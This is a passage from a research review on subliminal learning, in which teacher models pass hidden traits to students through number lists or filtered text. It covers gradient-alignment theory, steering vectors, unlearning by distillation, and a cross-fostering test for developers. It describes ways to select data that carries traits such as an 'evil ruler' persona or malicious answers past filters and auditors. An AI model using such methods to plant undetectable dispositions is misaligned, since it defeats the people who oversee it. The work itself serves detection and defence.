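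The two abilities also develop at different times. In the soft-label experiments, Pythia-160M became able to pass on a preference between its 1,000th and 2,000th pretraining steps, and to acquire one between its 2,000th and 4,000th. Checkpoints from step 2,000 could teach later ones in all 33 grids examined, but the later checkpoints taught them almost nothing, even though the later checkpoints had stronger preferences.

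How much of a preference a teacher passes on depends on more than the strength of that preference. When the researchers put the statements about bears at the start of each training document instead of the end, the teacher became about equally fond of bears but passed on much less of the preference. First-person statements produced the teachers with the strongest preference but the least transfer. These comparisons used one animal and one small model, so the details may not generalise, but they suggest that asking a teacher about its preferences is an unreliable way to predict what its students will acquire.

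Separate evidence indicates that the student can be the limiting factor. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method for finding the system prompt that best accounts for a set of number lists. The method recovered prompts naming the teacher's animal even from lists that had no effect on the student, so the information was in the data but the student had not learned it. Adding meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or training only its table of token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token), produced the preference in models that had shown no sign of it. A failed transfer between two models may therefore reflect the training method as much as their lack of kinship.

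### Transfer between model families

Pythia and OLMo are small by current standards, and the versions in these experiments were not trained to follow instructions. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested larger models that had this training (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B). They found that hidden traits passed much more weakly between these families than within a single model.

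They also looked into why. For each number list, they calculated

gap = log P(list | prompt with the trait) − average log P(list | neutral prompts)

where P is the probability that a model gives to the list. A positive gap means that the list is more typical of a model with the trait. A teacher's own lists have a positive gap on average *by the teacher's reckoning*, because it wrote them under that prompt. A student from another family may score the same lists quite differently.

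Liu and colleagues therefore used each student's scores to choose which of the teacher's lists it would train on. Transfer between families was still weaker than transfer within a family, even with the highest-scoring lists. In another test, they repeatedly replaced the training examples with ones that scored highly for the student at that point in training. This produced stronger preferences than random replacement in all six combinations of models and traits, though the size of the benefit varied widely. How highly the data score for the student evidently affects transfer, but selecting high-scoring data does not make up for the difference between families.

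Ordinary text seems to carry dispositions between model families more easily than numbers do. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) developed the method that Feng used to select pairs of better and worse answers. Their teacher selects examples from an existing collection instead of writing them, and a student from another family can then train on the selection.

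Each pair gets a score, where "prompt" stands for a system prompt that describes the trait:

score = [log P(better | prompt) − log P(worse | prompt)] − [log P(better) − log P(worse)]

Suppose that, without a prompt, the teacher gives the better answer a log probability of −40 and the worse one −42, a difference of 2. With a prompt telling it to answer in Spanish, the figures might be −45 and −48.5, a difference of 3.5. The score is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, so the prompt made the teacher favour the better answer more strongly. Most examples have little to do with the trait and score close to zero. The researchers keep those with the highest scores, on the theory that many weak effects in the same direction will add up to a strong one.

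In the Spanish experiment, the original collection contained no Spanish, but the student answered in Spanish after training on the selected examples. The method also produced the persona of an evil ruler and preferences for animals. Aden-Ali and colleagues report that the effects transfer across model families.

Syla and Li (2026) explain in lecture notes of the same name why one might expect this. The theory behind the method treats each request and answer as a direction in which training can push a model, and assumes that these directions are roughly the same for all models. Examples that push one model towards Spanish should then push another the same way. If this assumption held fully, number lists would also work about as well between families as within them. Liu and colleagues found that they do not, so models probably share these directions more for meaningful text than for numbers.

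The success with ordinary text is also less surprising than success with numbers would be. The researchers removed examples directly related to the trait, but real answers differ in tone, subject and style, and some of these differences may be related to the trait in ways that no filter catches. Different models would probably associate the same differences with the trait, since they have all learned the same human languages. Whether a trait passed through meaning or through statistical quirks makes little difference to a developer, but it matters a good deal for the claim that data with no connection to a trait can carry it between unrelated models. The best evidence for that claim is still the small gains in Pythia and OLMo.

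### Students that start from random weights

All the students so far had at least some pretraining. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied students with no previous training. They were working on unlearning, which means training a model to lose a capability that could be dangerous. The usual methods hide the capability without removing it, and a little further training brings it back.

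The researchers pretrained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both learned to imitate their teacher almost perfectly, so they were hard to tell apart by their outputs alone.

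The difference appeared when the researchers trained both students on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once been bilingual learned the language quickly, while the fresh one learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. In cross-fostering terms, the students had different origins but the same upbringing, and the effect of origin was not visible until the Korean training. The researchers saw the same pattern in arithmetic, with a teacher that had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division.

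Lee and colleagues next suppressed the bilingual model's Korean with standard unlearning methods and used the result as a teacher. A fresh student trained on this teacher's probabilities learned its English but not its suppressed Korean. The student was also much slower than the teacher to relearn Korean, and in some cases nearly as slow as a model that had never trained on it. Distillation gave less protection against relearning when the unlearning had worked badly. For example, one method left the arithmetic teacher with 62% accuracy on the sums it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on those it was supposed to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a better method.

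Starting from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried students that were only partly new. They mixed the teacher's weights with random noise:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × noise

The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher when α is 0, and as a newly initialized model when α and β are both 1. At intermediate values, it inherits partly from the teacher. Raising α made the hidden capability harder to recover, but distillation took more compute. At the strongest setting, the student was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% as much compute as retraining.

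A foreign student can acquire a teacher's preference for dogs but not its Korean. Tang and colleagues deliberately chose animals that their base models already tended to name, so training only had to strengthen an existing tendency. Learning a language takes a great many examples, and a teacher that suppresses its Korean provides none. The teachers that preferred dogs, by contrast, readily named them when prompted.

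Training a student from scratch might not protect it from simple preferences for long. Pythia-160M could acquire one from a teacher's probabilities by its 4,000th pretraining step, less than 3% of the way through. The dispositions that worry safety researchers may have something in common with both cases. A tendency to deceive could be easy to strengthen in any model trained on text about deception, as a preference for dogs was, but a teacher might show it as rarely as the unlearned model showed its knowledge of Korean. Neither group of researchers tested such a trait.

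## How unrelated data can carry a trait

The weights of a neural network affect many outputs. Training that makes a teacher fond of owls changes weights that also help it write lists of numbers, so its numbers change slightly. A student that starts with the same weights can reproduce those numbers by changing its weights in a similar way, and it may become fond of owls too. Cloud and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical argument that explains why shared starting weights help transfer the trait, but it leaves much about language models unexplained.

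### The shared-start argument

Suppose the teacher's weights equal the base model's plus a small change d, with one entry per weight. Let J be a table of how sensitive each output is to each weight. Because d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by approximately Jd.

The student starts as a copy of the base model, so Jd is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. If training minimises half the squared gap, the first step of gradient descent changes the student's weights by

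student's step = η JᵀJd

where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Jᵀ converts a gap in outputs into changes in weights, and the largest changes go to the weights that affect the outputs most.

To see whether this step takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply each entry of the step by the matching entry of d and add up the results. The sum is positive if the two changes point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite ones. Here it is

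d · (η JᵀJd) = η (Jd) · (Jd) = η |Jd|²

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs the student trains on.

The trait follows from this. Let L be a trait loss, meaning an error that falls as a model acquires the trait, and suppose that d came from a single gradient step that reduced L. Then d = −ε∇L, where ε is the teacher's learning rate and ∇L is the gradient. To first order (ignoring any curvature in L), the student's step changes its own trait loss by

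∇L · (η JᵀJd) = −(η/ε) |Jd|²

which is negative or zero. The student's trait loss therefore cannot rise, even though nothing in its training mentions the trait.

For example, a model with two weights and one output might have J = (1, 1) and d = (1, 0.5). The gap in outputs is then 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Without the learning rate, the student's step is 1.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5). The dot product of this step with d is 1.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, which is the square of the gap.

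A student with J = (−1, 1) and the same gap of 1.5 takes the step (−1.5, 1.5), whose product with d is −1.5 + 0.75 = −0.75. This student gets better at imitating the teacher's output while moving away from the trait. For a student with J = (1, −0.5), the product is 1.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.125, so this student moves toward the trait. Without a shared start, the product can have either sign, so the student could still acquire the trait but is not guaranteed to move toward it.

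The example makes a trait look easier to pass to a student from another base model than it is, for two reasons. It assumes that changing the teacher's first weight has the same effect as changing the student's first weight, which is unlikely if the two models were developed separately. It also assumes that the gap between teacher and student comes entirely from the trait. In practice, two base models differ in thousands of ways before anyone adds a trait, and the student has to close all of those gaps at once.

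### Changes that do not show in the outputs

The product can also be zero. If d = (1, −1) and J = (1, 1), the teacher's two changes cancel out and its output stays the same, so the student has nothing to learn from. Even when d does change the output, the student may recover only part of d. With d = (1, 0.5), a student trained until its output matches the teacher's ends up at (0.75, 0.75). Its two changes add up to 1.5, as the teacher's do, but they are equal, while the teacher's first change was larger than its second.

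In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained small networks to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained the teacher further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the network as it was before the swap and learned only to imitate the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits.

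A small, fully connected network passed on about 41% of the teacher's tendency to confuse trousers with sandals, with a standard error of 16 points. Two convolutional networks (the usual design for images) passed on practically none of it, although their students also shared the teacher's start. Zhang and Chen had estimated from J how much of the relevant change was visible in the digit outputs. Their estimate was 0.11 for the fully connected network and about zero for the convolutional ones. In a simulated quantum network the estimate was 0.73, and the student acquired 95% of the tendency. Four designs are too few to establish a precise relationship, but they show that a shared start is not enough on its own.

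The inputs also affect what shows in the outputs. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue that random inputs work well because they exercise more of the network than ordinary inputs do. In their digit experiments, students learned more from random noise than from real images. They also tested a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats. Students named cats in 90.8% of their answers after training on the teacher's responses to random numbers, compared with 63.1% for random gibberish and 34.3% for medical questions. Gibberish is at least as varied as numbers, so their explanation does not account for why numbers worked better.

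### From one step to many

The proof covers a teacher that has changed only slightly and a student that takes one small training step. Real students take hundreds or thousands of steps, and J changes as the weights do. Zhang and Chen therefore take the proof to apply near the shared starting point. As they raised the teacher's learning rate, which moved it further from that point, students at first learned more from it and then less.

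Most research on what happens over many training steps uses a test devised by Cloud and colleagues, in which a small network classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, gave the network 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three that stood for nothing. They trained the teacher on real digits using only the first ten. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match its three meaningless outputs on images of pure noise, so it never saw a digit or a label during training. It still classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55.28% over 100 runs, which ranged from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%.

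At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction in which imitation pushed the weights with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. The two directions were aligned on 78% of the steps, but only barely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The student learned digits through this slight, recurring bias.

To check that this bias was the cause, the researchers removed the part of each training step that pointed towards better digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the teacher's meaningless outputs as closely as before. This is strong evidence that the bias was the cause in the small network. A milder intervention held the student close to its original outputs early in training, then gradually relaxed this constraint. Accuracy still reached 48.97%, so temporarily weakening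 the bias mostly delayed the learning.

In a similar test by Li and colleagues, students reached 75.16% accuracy when they shared the teacher's initialisation and 9.52% when they did not. To explain why learning persists over many steps, Li and colleagues split each of the student's updates into a part that always favours the teacher's task and two parts that can point in any direction, one due to changes in J and the other due to the teacher's other training examples. They assume that the last two are noise that averages out. This assumption fits the weak, persistent bias in Kitkana and Arora's runs, but Li and colleagues do not prove it.

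### Teachers that have only a prompt

The argument as it stands does not apply to most of the animal experiments. Their teachers were prompted and have the same weights as the base model, so d is zero.

In a related argument for this case, Liu and colleagues calculate how much the trait prompt raises the log probability of each number list. They prove that this gap cannot be negative on average over the teacher's own lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher writes 7 with a probability of 0.6 under the owl prompt and 0.5 under a neutral one, and otherwise writes 4. The gap is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for a 7 and log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for a 4. The average under the owl prompt is 0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22, or about 0.02. Four answers in ten have a negative gap, but over thousands of answers the positive gaps outweigh the negative ones.

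A positive gap in the data does not guarantee that the student will move towards the trait, so Liu and colleagues also measured this movement. They trained the student for a single step on each of 1,000 lists. A list's gap correlated only weakly with how far that step moved the student towards the trait (0.05 to 0.27). They then sorted lists into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. Across these groups, the correlation between gap and movement was 0.77 to 0.85.

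Some of this increase comes from comparing groups, since averaging over many lists removes much of the noise in single ones. But the pattern resembles the one in the digit networks, where a weak tendency at each step added up to a large effect. Liu and colleagues also penalised students for moving along the trait direction during training, and the rate of malicious answers fell from 29.55% to 6.45%. The penalty depends on the probabilities of a fixed set of test answers, so it may have suppressed the trait directly, regardless of how the students acquired it.

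### Entangled and divergence tokens

These arguments do not establish which parts of a number list matter. Zur and colleagues suggested early on that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens. A language model scores a very large vocabulary using only a few thousand internal values, so it cannot adjust every token's score independently. Hadley and Gultepe give the example of "owl" and "087". If they share a direction inside the model, a prompt that makes "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely, and a student that trains on lists containing "087" becomes more likely to write "owl".

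Zur and colleagues found that certain numbers raise the scores of certain animals, and vice versa. However, Schrodi and colleagues later trained students only on tokens that were not entangled in this way, and the students still acquired the preference, so entanglement may contribute to the effect but is not necessary for it.

Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the positions in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. If an owl-lover and a cat-lover would both continue a list with 412, that number doesn't distinguish them. Only a small fraction of tokens do, and these account for most of the trait's transfer. This agrees with the shared-start argument, in which a student learns only where the trait has changed the teacher's output. But Blank and colleagues point out that locating the signal does not explain how a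 different number changes a student's favourite animal.

### How much the number frequencies carry

A teacher's lists could carry a trait in how often each number appears, or in how the numbers relate to one another and to the request. Tang and colleagues separated these possibilities by building artificial lists. They counted how often each number came first in 10,000 of the teacher's answers, then took the original model's lists and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those counts. The new lists kept the numbers the teacher used most often but lost any connection between one number and the next, or between the numbers and the request.

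In Pythia, students trained on the artificial lists acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the teacher's real ones, across four animals and three versions of the model. For dogs in the original Pythia-160M, the student's probability of naming the animal was 0.730 with real lists, 0.459 with artificial ones and 0.011 in the control, which gives (0.459 − 0.011) / (0.730 − 0.011), or 62%. In four OLMo models with a preference for elephants, the range was only 5% to 36%.

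The particular numbers matter, not only how unevenly the teacher uses them. When the researchers kept the uneven pattern but reassigned it to other numbers of the same length, the preference fell nearly to the control level in five of six comparisons. A list with one of the teacher's numbers followed by nine of the original model's also passed on the preference less well than that number alone.

The Pythia figures can make frequencies seem more important than they are. The teachers' answers averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers each, so there was hardly any order to destroy. The teachers had learned to stop early because they acquired their preference from examples that ended right after the animal's name. The artificial lists had about ten numbers each, which gave the student more chances to learn which numbers the teacher used most. When Tang and colleagues cut the artificial lists for dogs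 to one number, the share kept fell from 62% to 29%. They also tried twelve teachers that wrote longer answers, and for these the full artificial lists kept only 11% on average.

Frequencies therefore seem to carry much of the signal when a teacher writes a single number, but much less when it writes a longer list. This would help reconcile these results with earlier experiments, in which shuffling the numbers across all of a teacher's answers sharply reduced transfer even though it changed only their order. Cloud and colleagues found this in GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues found it in Qwen and Gemma. List length is not the whole explanation, though, because the strongest OLMo teachers also wrote mostly one number at a time and their artificial lists still worked poorly.

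The request also matters. Tang and colleagues put 10 to 20 random example numbers in each request, using the same ones for the biased teacher and the control. When they deleted these examples from the student's training data and left the teacher's answers unchanged, the average gain after five passes fell from 22 to 11 percentage points. The examples are unrelated to dogs, but the student evidently learns more from the teacher's numbers when its training data also includes the examples the teacher was given.

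### Steering vectors

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can shift the model's behaviour by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of the same length, to the activations. Blank and colleagues propose that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that training on numbers can change a student's preference because the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations.

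The teacher's vector is the average difference between the activations under the cat prompt and under a neutral prompt. The student's vector is the average difference between the trained student's activations and the original model's, both under a neutral prompt. As training went on, the student's activations shifted more and more in the direction of the teacher's vector. A control student's shift had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the teacher's vector.

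The resemblance could be a by-product of learning the preference, so the researchers also intervened. They removed each vector to find out whether the effect needs it, and added it to find out whether it is enough:

| | Vector removed | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, while writing numbers | From a teacher with the cat prompt: its students acquired almost none of the preference | To a model without the prompt: its students acquired the preference |
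| Student, while answering questions | From a trained student: more than half of the preference disappeared | To the original model: the preference rose significantly |

The teacher's vector passes both tests fairly convincingly, but the student's passes them only in part, since removing it leaves some of the preference and adding it does not reproduce the full effect. Blank and colleagues accept that steering vectors are not a complete explanation.

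In their account, a vector has some effects that follow from its meaning, such as mentioning cats more often, and others that are incidental and specific to the model, such as a slight preference for certain digits. Filtering the data removes traces of the meaningful effects but leaves the incidental ones. When the student adjusts its activations to reproduce the digits, the adjustment that works best is the original vector, which also makes it mention cats more often. Adding the same vector at every position has the same effect as adding an extra set of weights. A teacher that has only a prompt would then behave roughly like a base model with a small change d, so the shared-start argument would apply to it after all.

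This would also explain why a student can end up preferring green when its teacher prefers emerald, even if the digits it is trained on have nothing to do with colour. The student recovers an approximate vector for emerald, which is probably also close to the vector for green.

Two further results fit the account. Blank and colleagues trained students on data from teachers with *random* vectors, and these students learned the vectors too, without acquiring any recognisable trait. Li and colleagues trained students to match a cat-loving teacher's activations directly, using only a few of the 3,584 numbers at each position. When students matched two to five randomly chosen numbers, they named cats in 50% to 63% of their answers, compared with about 3% for an unbiased model. A single vector that affects nearly every activation would produce this result.

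The account also predicts that a trait will not transfer if no vector can produce it. In Qwen, vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the original model's favourite animal, and students did not acquire those preferences from number lists either. Tang and colleagues found that, across 102 Pythia teachers, knowing a teacher's vector barely improved predictions of transfer based on the strength of the teacher's own preference. But these teachers all preferred dogs and differed only in how they had learned that preference, so the results do not test the original claim that vectors help to predict why a preference for wolves transfers and one for frogs does not.

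### Arbitrary structure in the weights

The link between a trait and a teacher's numbers could come from an association the model learned, such as the one between cats and nine lives. It could also be an accident of the weights, left over from random initialisation or from representing many concepts in limited space. A careful auditor might notice too many nines in the data but has no way to recognise an accidental link.

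Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the weights. Their reasoning was that noise should drown out connections the model had learned, so the effect should weaken if it depends on those. If it depends on accidental connections, adding more of them should strengthen it. For each table of weights W, they set

W ← W + σ · std(W) · noise

where std(W) is the standard deviation of the weights in the table. They chose σ = 0.10 for Gemma 2B and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest values at which the models could still follow instructions. Each noisy model then served as both teacher and student.

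The noise increased transfer by an average of 1.9-fold in Gemma and 1.3-fold in Llama over ten repetitions. It had little effect on which animals the models preferred before training. The increase may have been smaller in Llama partly because students of prompted Llama teachers already named the teacher's animal almost every time, which left little room for an increase.

The result counts against the idea that transfer depends mainly on learned associations. It is weaker evidence that accidental structure carries the signal in ordinary models, as Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge. A noisy model might be easier to change whatever it is trained on. One test would be to give the teacher and student different noise, making them slightly less related. If accidental structure carries the trait, transfer should fall well below its level with shared noise. Hadley and Gultepe mention this variant but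 did not try it.

Hadley and Gultepe compare the teacher to a random network that turns prompts into lists of numbers. On this view, prompts about tigers and lions need not produce similar lists, which would explain why nobody can identify the animal by reading the numbers.

### The disagreement over prompted teachers

Blank and colleagues' account is partly compatible with Hadley and Gultepe's. A vector's incidental effects on digits are the kind of accidental structure Hadley and Gultepe have in mind. The two groups disagree about what a student learns from a teacher that has only a prompt.

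Hadley and Gultepe compared students of teachers given a cat prompt with students of teachers steered by adding a cat vector at one layer. Students of the steered teachers changed in the direction of that vector, matching it most closely at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of the prompted teachers showed no such match at any layer, although they acquired the preference at least as strongly. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that number lists carry detailed information about how the teacher got its trait, and that students of prompted teachers do not imitate a steering vector. However, Blank and colleagues' main evidence comes from prompted teachers.

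Part of the conflict probably arises because the two studies used different vectors for comparison. Blank and colleagues measured the change that the teacher's own prompt makes. Hadley and Gultepe asked the model to "Tell me about" each of 55 animals and subtracted the average activations from those for cats. Loving cats differs from being about to describe them, so a student could follow the first direction without coming close to the second.

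This does not resolve everything, because Hadley and Gultepe also ran a test that needs no comparison vector. They froze the model and trained only one vector on the number lists. This worked even better than training a whole adapter when the lists came from steered teachers, but it failed when they came from prompted teachers. However, they placed the vector at one chosen layer, and a prompt alters the activations at every layer, so smaller changes spread over many layers might have worked. The two teams also had only one model in common, Llama 3.1, and Blank and colleagues checked only some of their findings in it.

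More recent evidence favours a version of the steering-vector account. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* compared the constant shift in 30 students' activations with the change in activations that their teachers' prompts caused on the same text. The average cosine similarity was 0.63, and the students had moved 26% of the way along the teacher's direction. Each student's shift was also closer to its own teacher's direction than to those of teachers with similar traits.

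Prompted students therefore seem to move towards their teacher's prompt, but a fixed vector captures only part of what they learn. If a student added the same vector everywhere, its preference should appear under any system prompt, but Nief and colleagues found that changing the prompt often weakened or removed the preference. Measuring both comparison vectors in the same students could settle much of the dispute.

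### Animal names in soft labels

With soft labels, a trait can transfer partly because the teacher's probabilities include the animal's name. Tang and colleagues measured how much this contributes by training students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Words related to bears appeared in the bear-loving teacher's top ten more than a hundred times as often as they did in the original model's, although most of the changes in the top ten had nothing to do with animals. The researchers then removed 43 tokens, the spellings of ten animal names, from both models' calculations. Transfer fell sharply, but it stayed above the control level when teacher and student shared a base model.

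The rest may come from unrelated tokens, as the shared-start argument predicts, or from related words such as "cub" that were still in the calculation. The text itself is an unlikely source. In similar soft-label runs, a larger model checked samples of the filtered text and flagged a possible reference to the target animal in only 0.29% of the students' passages and 0.09% of the controls'.

### Transfer between different models

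A complete explanation has to cover both why a shared base model helps so much and why students from other base models sometimes acquire a little of the preference. With soft labels, the animal names probably account for most of the transfer between different base models, since removing them in the ten-token test left hardly any transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

Number lists are harder to explain. The shared-start argument doesn't rule out transfer between different models, but it gives no reason to expect it. In the digit networks, students with a different initialisation from the teacher's learned nothing. Those models start from random weights, and nothing else gives them a common structure. Li and colleagues conclude from this result that a shared initialisation is a strict prerequisite, which is too strong a claim for language models, given the small gains in Pythia and OLMo.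 Language models with different initialisations still train on similar text, so they may learn to treat some numbers similarly. In the two-weight example, this would make the student's J resemble the teacher's and the product more likely to be positive.

Hadley and Gultepe's account is the hardest to reconcile with these gains, because accidental features of one model's weights should not affect another model. But they allow for an exception, reasoning that a shared starting point is necessary if the relevant structure does not arise naturally from training on similar data. The gains suggest that some of this structure does arise naturally.

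Blank and colleagues say their account explains why subliminal learning does not cross between models. They tested whether a vector from one model helped to predict number lists written by another with the same trait. OLMo 3's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists, whereas vectors from each of two versions of OLMo 3 helped to predict the other version's lists. The account still allows weak transfer, because if a few of a vector's effects on numbers come from its meaning, such as a cat-lover's nines, those could transfer to another model even if the rest did not. Meaningful text would preserve many more effects that come from meaning, which may be why it carries traits between model families more easily than numbers do.

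Entangled tokens could work the same way if different models happened to link the same numbers with the same animals. Divergence tokens don't help here because they are defined by what the teachers would write, not by how a student responds.

Weak transfer fits most easily with the account of Liu and colleagues, who treat a student's sensitivity as a matter of degree. A student from any family can acquire the trait if it is sensitive to enough of the teacher's signal for the useful updates to outweigh the noise. This account is consistent with nearly every result so far, partly because it does not specify what makes one model sensitive to a signal and another not.

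The number-frequency experiment could help fill this gap. If unrelated models share a few associations between numbers and animals, artificial lists should work about as well between base models as the teacher's real lists do. If transfer depends on order and context instead, the artificial lists should fail. Tang and colleagues have so far tried these lists only on students from the same pretraining run as the teacher.

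## Applying the biological designs to a distilled model

Treating a student's base model as its origin and its training data as its rearing is a good way to plan experiments. The analogy is less accurate as a description of the models, and its inaccuracies affect what a developer can conclude from a result.

### Where the comparison fits poorly

A child gets half of each parent's genes, but a student made from the teacher's base model gets all of the teacher's starting weights. If the teacher's trait comes from a prompt, such as an instruction to love owls, the two models have identical weights until the student's training begins. The teacher is then more like an identical twin than a parent. The closest biological case is an inbred strain of mice, in which a pup shares practically all its genes with any foster mother from the strain.

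A trait that exists only in a prompt cannot be in the weights that the student inherits. Suppose a developer trains 100 copies of one base model, half on number lists from a teacher that prefers owls and half on neutral lists. The copies start with identical weights, so Var(G) and the heritability of the owl preference are both zero. Transfer may still depend heavily on those shared weights, just as the number of fingers a person has depends heavily on genes.

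The student picks up the trait from the teacher's outputs, as in social learning. But a young mongoose learns to smash open its food by watching its escort do it, whereas nothing in the student's training data expresses a preference.

In cross-fostering, a begging pup can change how its foster parent treats it. Hard-label distillation avoids this problem because the teacher writes all its answers before training starts. On-policy distillation brings the problem back, because the student writes the text and the teacher responds to it. Once a student starts to mention bears, it trains on different text from a student that doesn't. A fair comparison of base models would therefore need an extra group of students that all train on the same fixed text.

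"Origin" is a safer term than "biological" for the base model's influence, because nothing in a distilled model corresponds exactly to biology. Only a network's design and its random initialisation exist before any training. In Pythia, sharing an initialisation gave a small part of the advantage of sharing a base model, and in OLMo it gave no detectable advantage. Most of the advantage seems to come from weights shaped by pretraining, which is itself a form of learning. The origin effect in cross-fostering is similarly ambiguous, since it can include the influence of the womb as well as the genes.

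### Social learning, inheritance or interaction

The result is arguably social learning, because the information came from another agent's products. Biologists test for social learning by comparing animals with and without a demonstrator, and students pass the equivalent test when those taught by teachers with the trait show it more than matched controls do. An animal in such a test acquires a behaviour that the demonstrator performed, whereas the student acquires one that never appeared in its training data. That makes this an odd kind of social learning, but the information still came from the teacher.

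The comparison to biological inheritance is harder to defend. The best argument for it is that number lists transmit a trait much more strongly between models with the same base. But a placebo student has the same base and does not acquire the trait, so the base alone cannot transmit it. A fairer description is that the student inherits a readiness to learn from certain teachers, much as finches copy a song best when its tempo matches their family's.

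That readiness is an interaction, and Liu and colleagues provide the numbers to check it. They had three models write number lists under an owl-loving prompt, let each student's base model pick the most promising 10,000 lists from each teacher, and trained students in all nine combinations. The table gives the percentage of answers that named owls:

| | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
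|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen teacher | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama teacher | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma teacher | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Analyzing the Qwen and Llama results as a cross-fostering experiment gives an origin effect of 5.7 − 3.9 = 1.8 and a teacher effect that is also 1.8. The interaction is (10.4 − 1.0) − (1.0 − 6.8) = 15.2, which is close to the extreme case in which everything depends on whether origin and teacher match. The exact size of the interaction is uncertain because the standard deviation across three training seeds was about 6 points in both matched groups.

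Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale of measurement. Tang and colleagues found that transfer among checkpoints of one Pythia model was roughly a teacher factor multiplied by a student factor. That is an interaction on the ordinary scale, since a good teacher adds more to a responsive student. It disappears on a logarithmic scale, because log(a × b) = log a + log b. No change of scale can remove the interaction between Qwen and Llama, because which teacher has the larger effect depends on the student. The Qwen teacher had about ten times the Llama teacher's effect on Qwen students, but about a seventh of the Llama teacher's effect on Llama students.

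"Interaction" is the most accurate label for number lists, though it describes a pattern of results and does not explain the mechanism. Whichever label is used, the teacher's data caused the difference between trait and placebo students, and the size of that difference depends on the student's base model. It would also be a mistake to call a student's preference, say, 60% inherited and 40% learned, because the shares would change with the models and data in the sample.

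### A test for a developer

A developer who wants to know whether a trait will pass to new models can run a full cross-fostering experiment. Three base models are enough to start with. From each one, the developer makes two teachers by the same procedure, one with the trait and one placebo, such as a model fine-tuned on similar documents that leave the trait out. All six teachers answer the same requests, and the developer trains students from all three base models on each teacher's answers. For teacher base t and student base s,

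transfer(t, s) = trait score after trait teacher t − trait score after placebo teacher t

Averaging over students shows how effective each base model is as a teacher, and averaging over teachers shows how responsive each is as a student. Comparing matched pairs (t = s) with mismatched ones shows the effect of sharing a base. Every base model takes both roles, so the grid also shows what happens when two models swap roles.

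The placebo students make up half the cost, but the results would be hard to interpret without them. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained models on a neutral teacher's data, and the probability of naming a given animal still went up and down. These changes were largest for animals the model already tended to name, with a correlation of 0.83 for maths solutions and 0.87 for number lists. Testing a trait that the base model already shows therefore takes more placebo students than testing a rare one.

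Most of the repetition should come from new datasets, since Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the data mattered much more than the training seed. Generating six datasets from each of the six teachers, and training one student of each of the three kinds on every dataset, gives 108 students.

The system prompt should be the same in training and in the main test, because a mismatch can hide a trait. The developer should also test under the prompt that users will get. The format of the question can also hide a trait. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) trained students on an animal-loving teacher's step-by-step reasoning. The students rarely expressed the preference when asked the standard questions, but did so more often when the questions also asked for reasoning.

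The developer should choose the trait measures before seeing any results. If they test 40 traits at the usual 5% threshold, about two will seem to transfer by chance. The list should include close relatives of the teacher's trait, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* found that training often made the teacher's trait or a related one more probable. The developer should measure probabilities as well as sampled answers, at several points in training, because Yanagisawa and colleagues saw preferences spike and then reverse before training ended.

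A small pilot could also give the wrong answer. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a signal that looks vague or harmless in a small dataset can become stronger and more specific to the teacher's trait as independent examples accumulate. It recommends running evaluations on as much data as developers will use.

It would also be useful to include students whose teacher has a planted trait known to transfer easily. If these students don't acquire the trait, the experiment was probably too insensitive to detect anything else.

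The design works best when the developer makes the teachers, because a finished model from another company usually has no control version that differs only in the trait. The developer can substitute a different teacher, but then any other difference between the two teachers could explain the result.

### What each pattern of results would mean

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Trait students beat placebo students whatever their base | All the students tested can learn the trait from these data, so switching among these bases will not help |
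| They do so only when teacher and student share a base | Transfer depends on the match, and a different base should reduce it for this trait and type of data |
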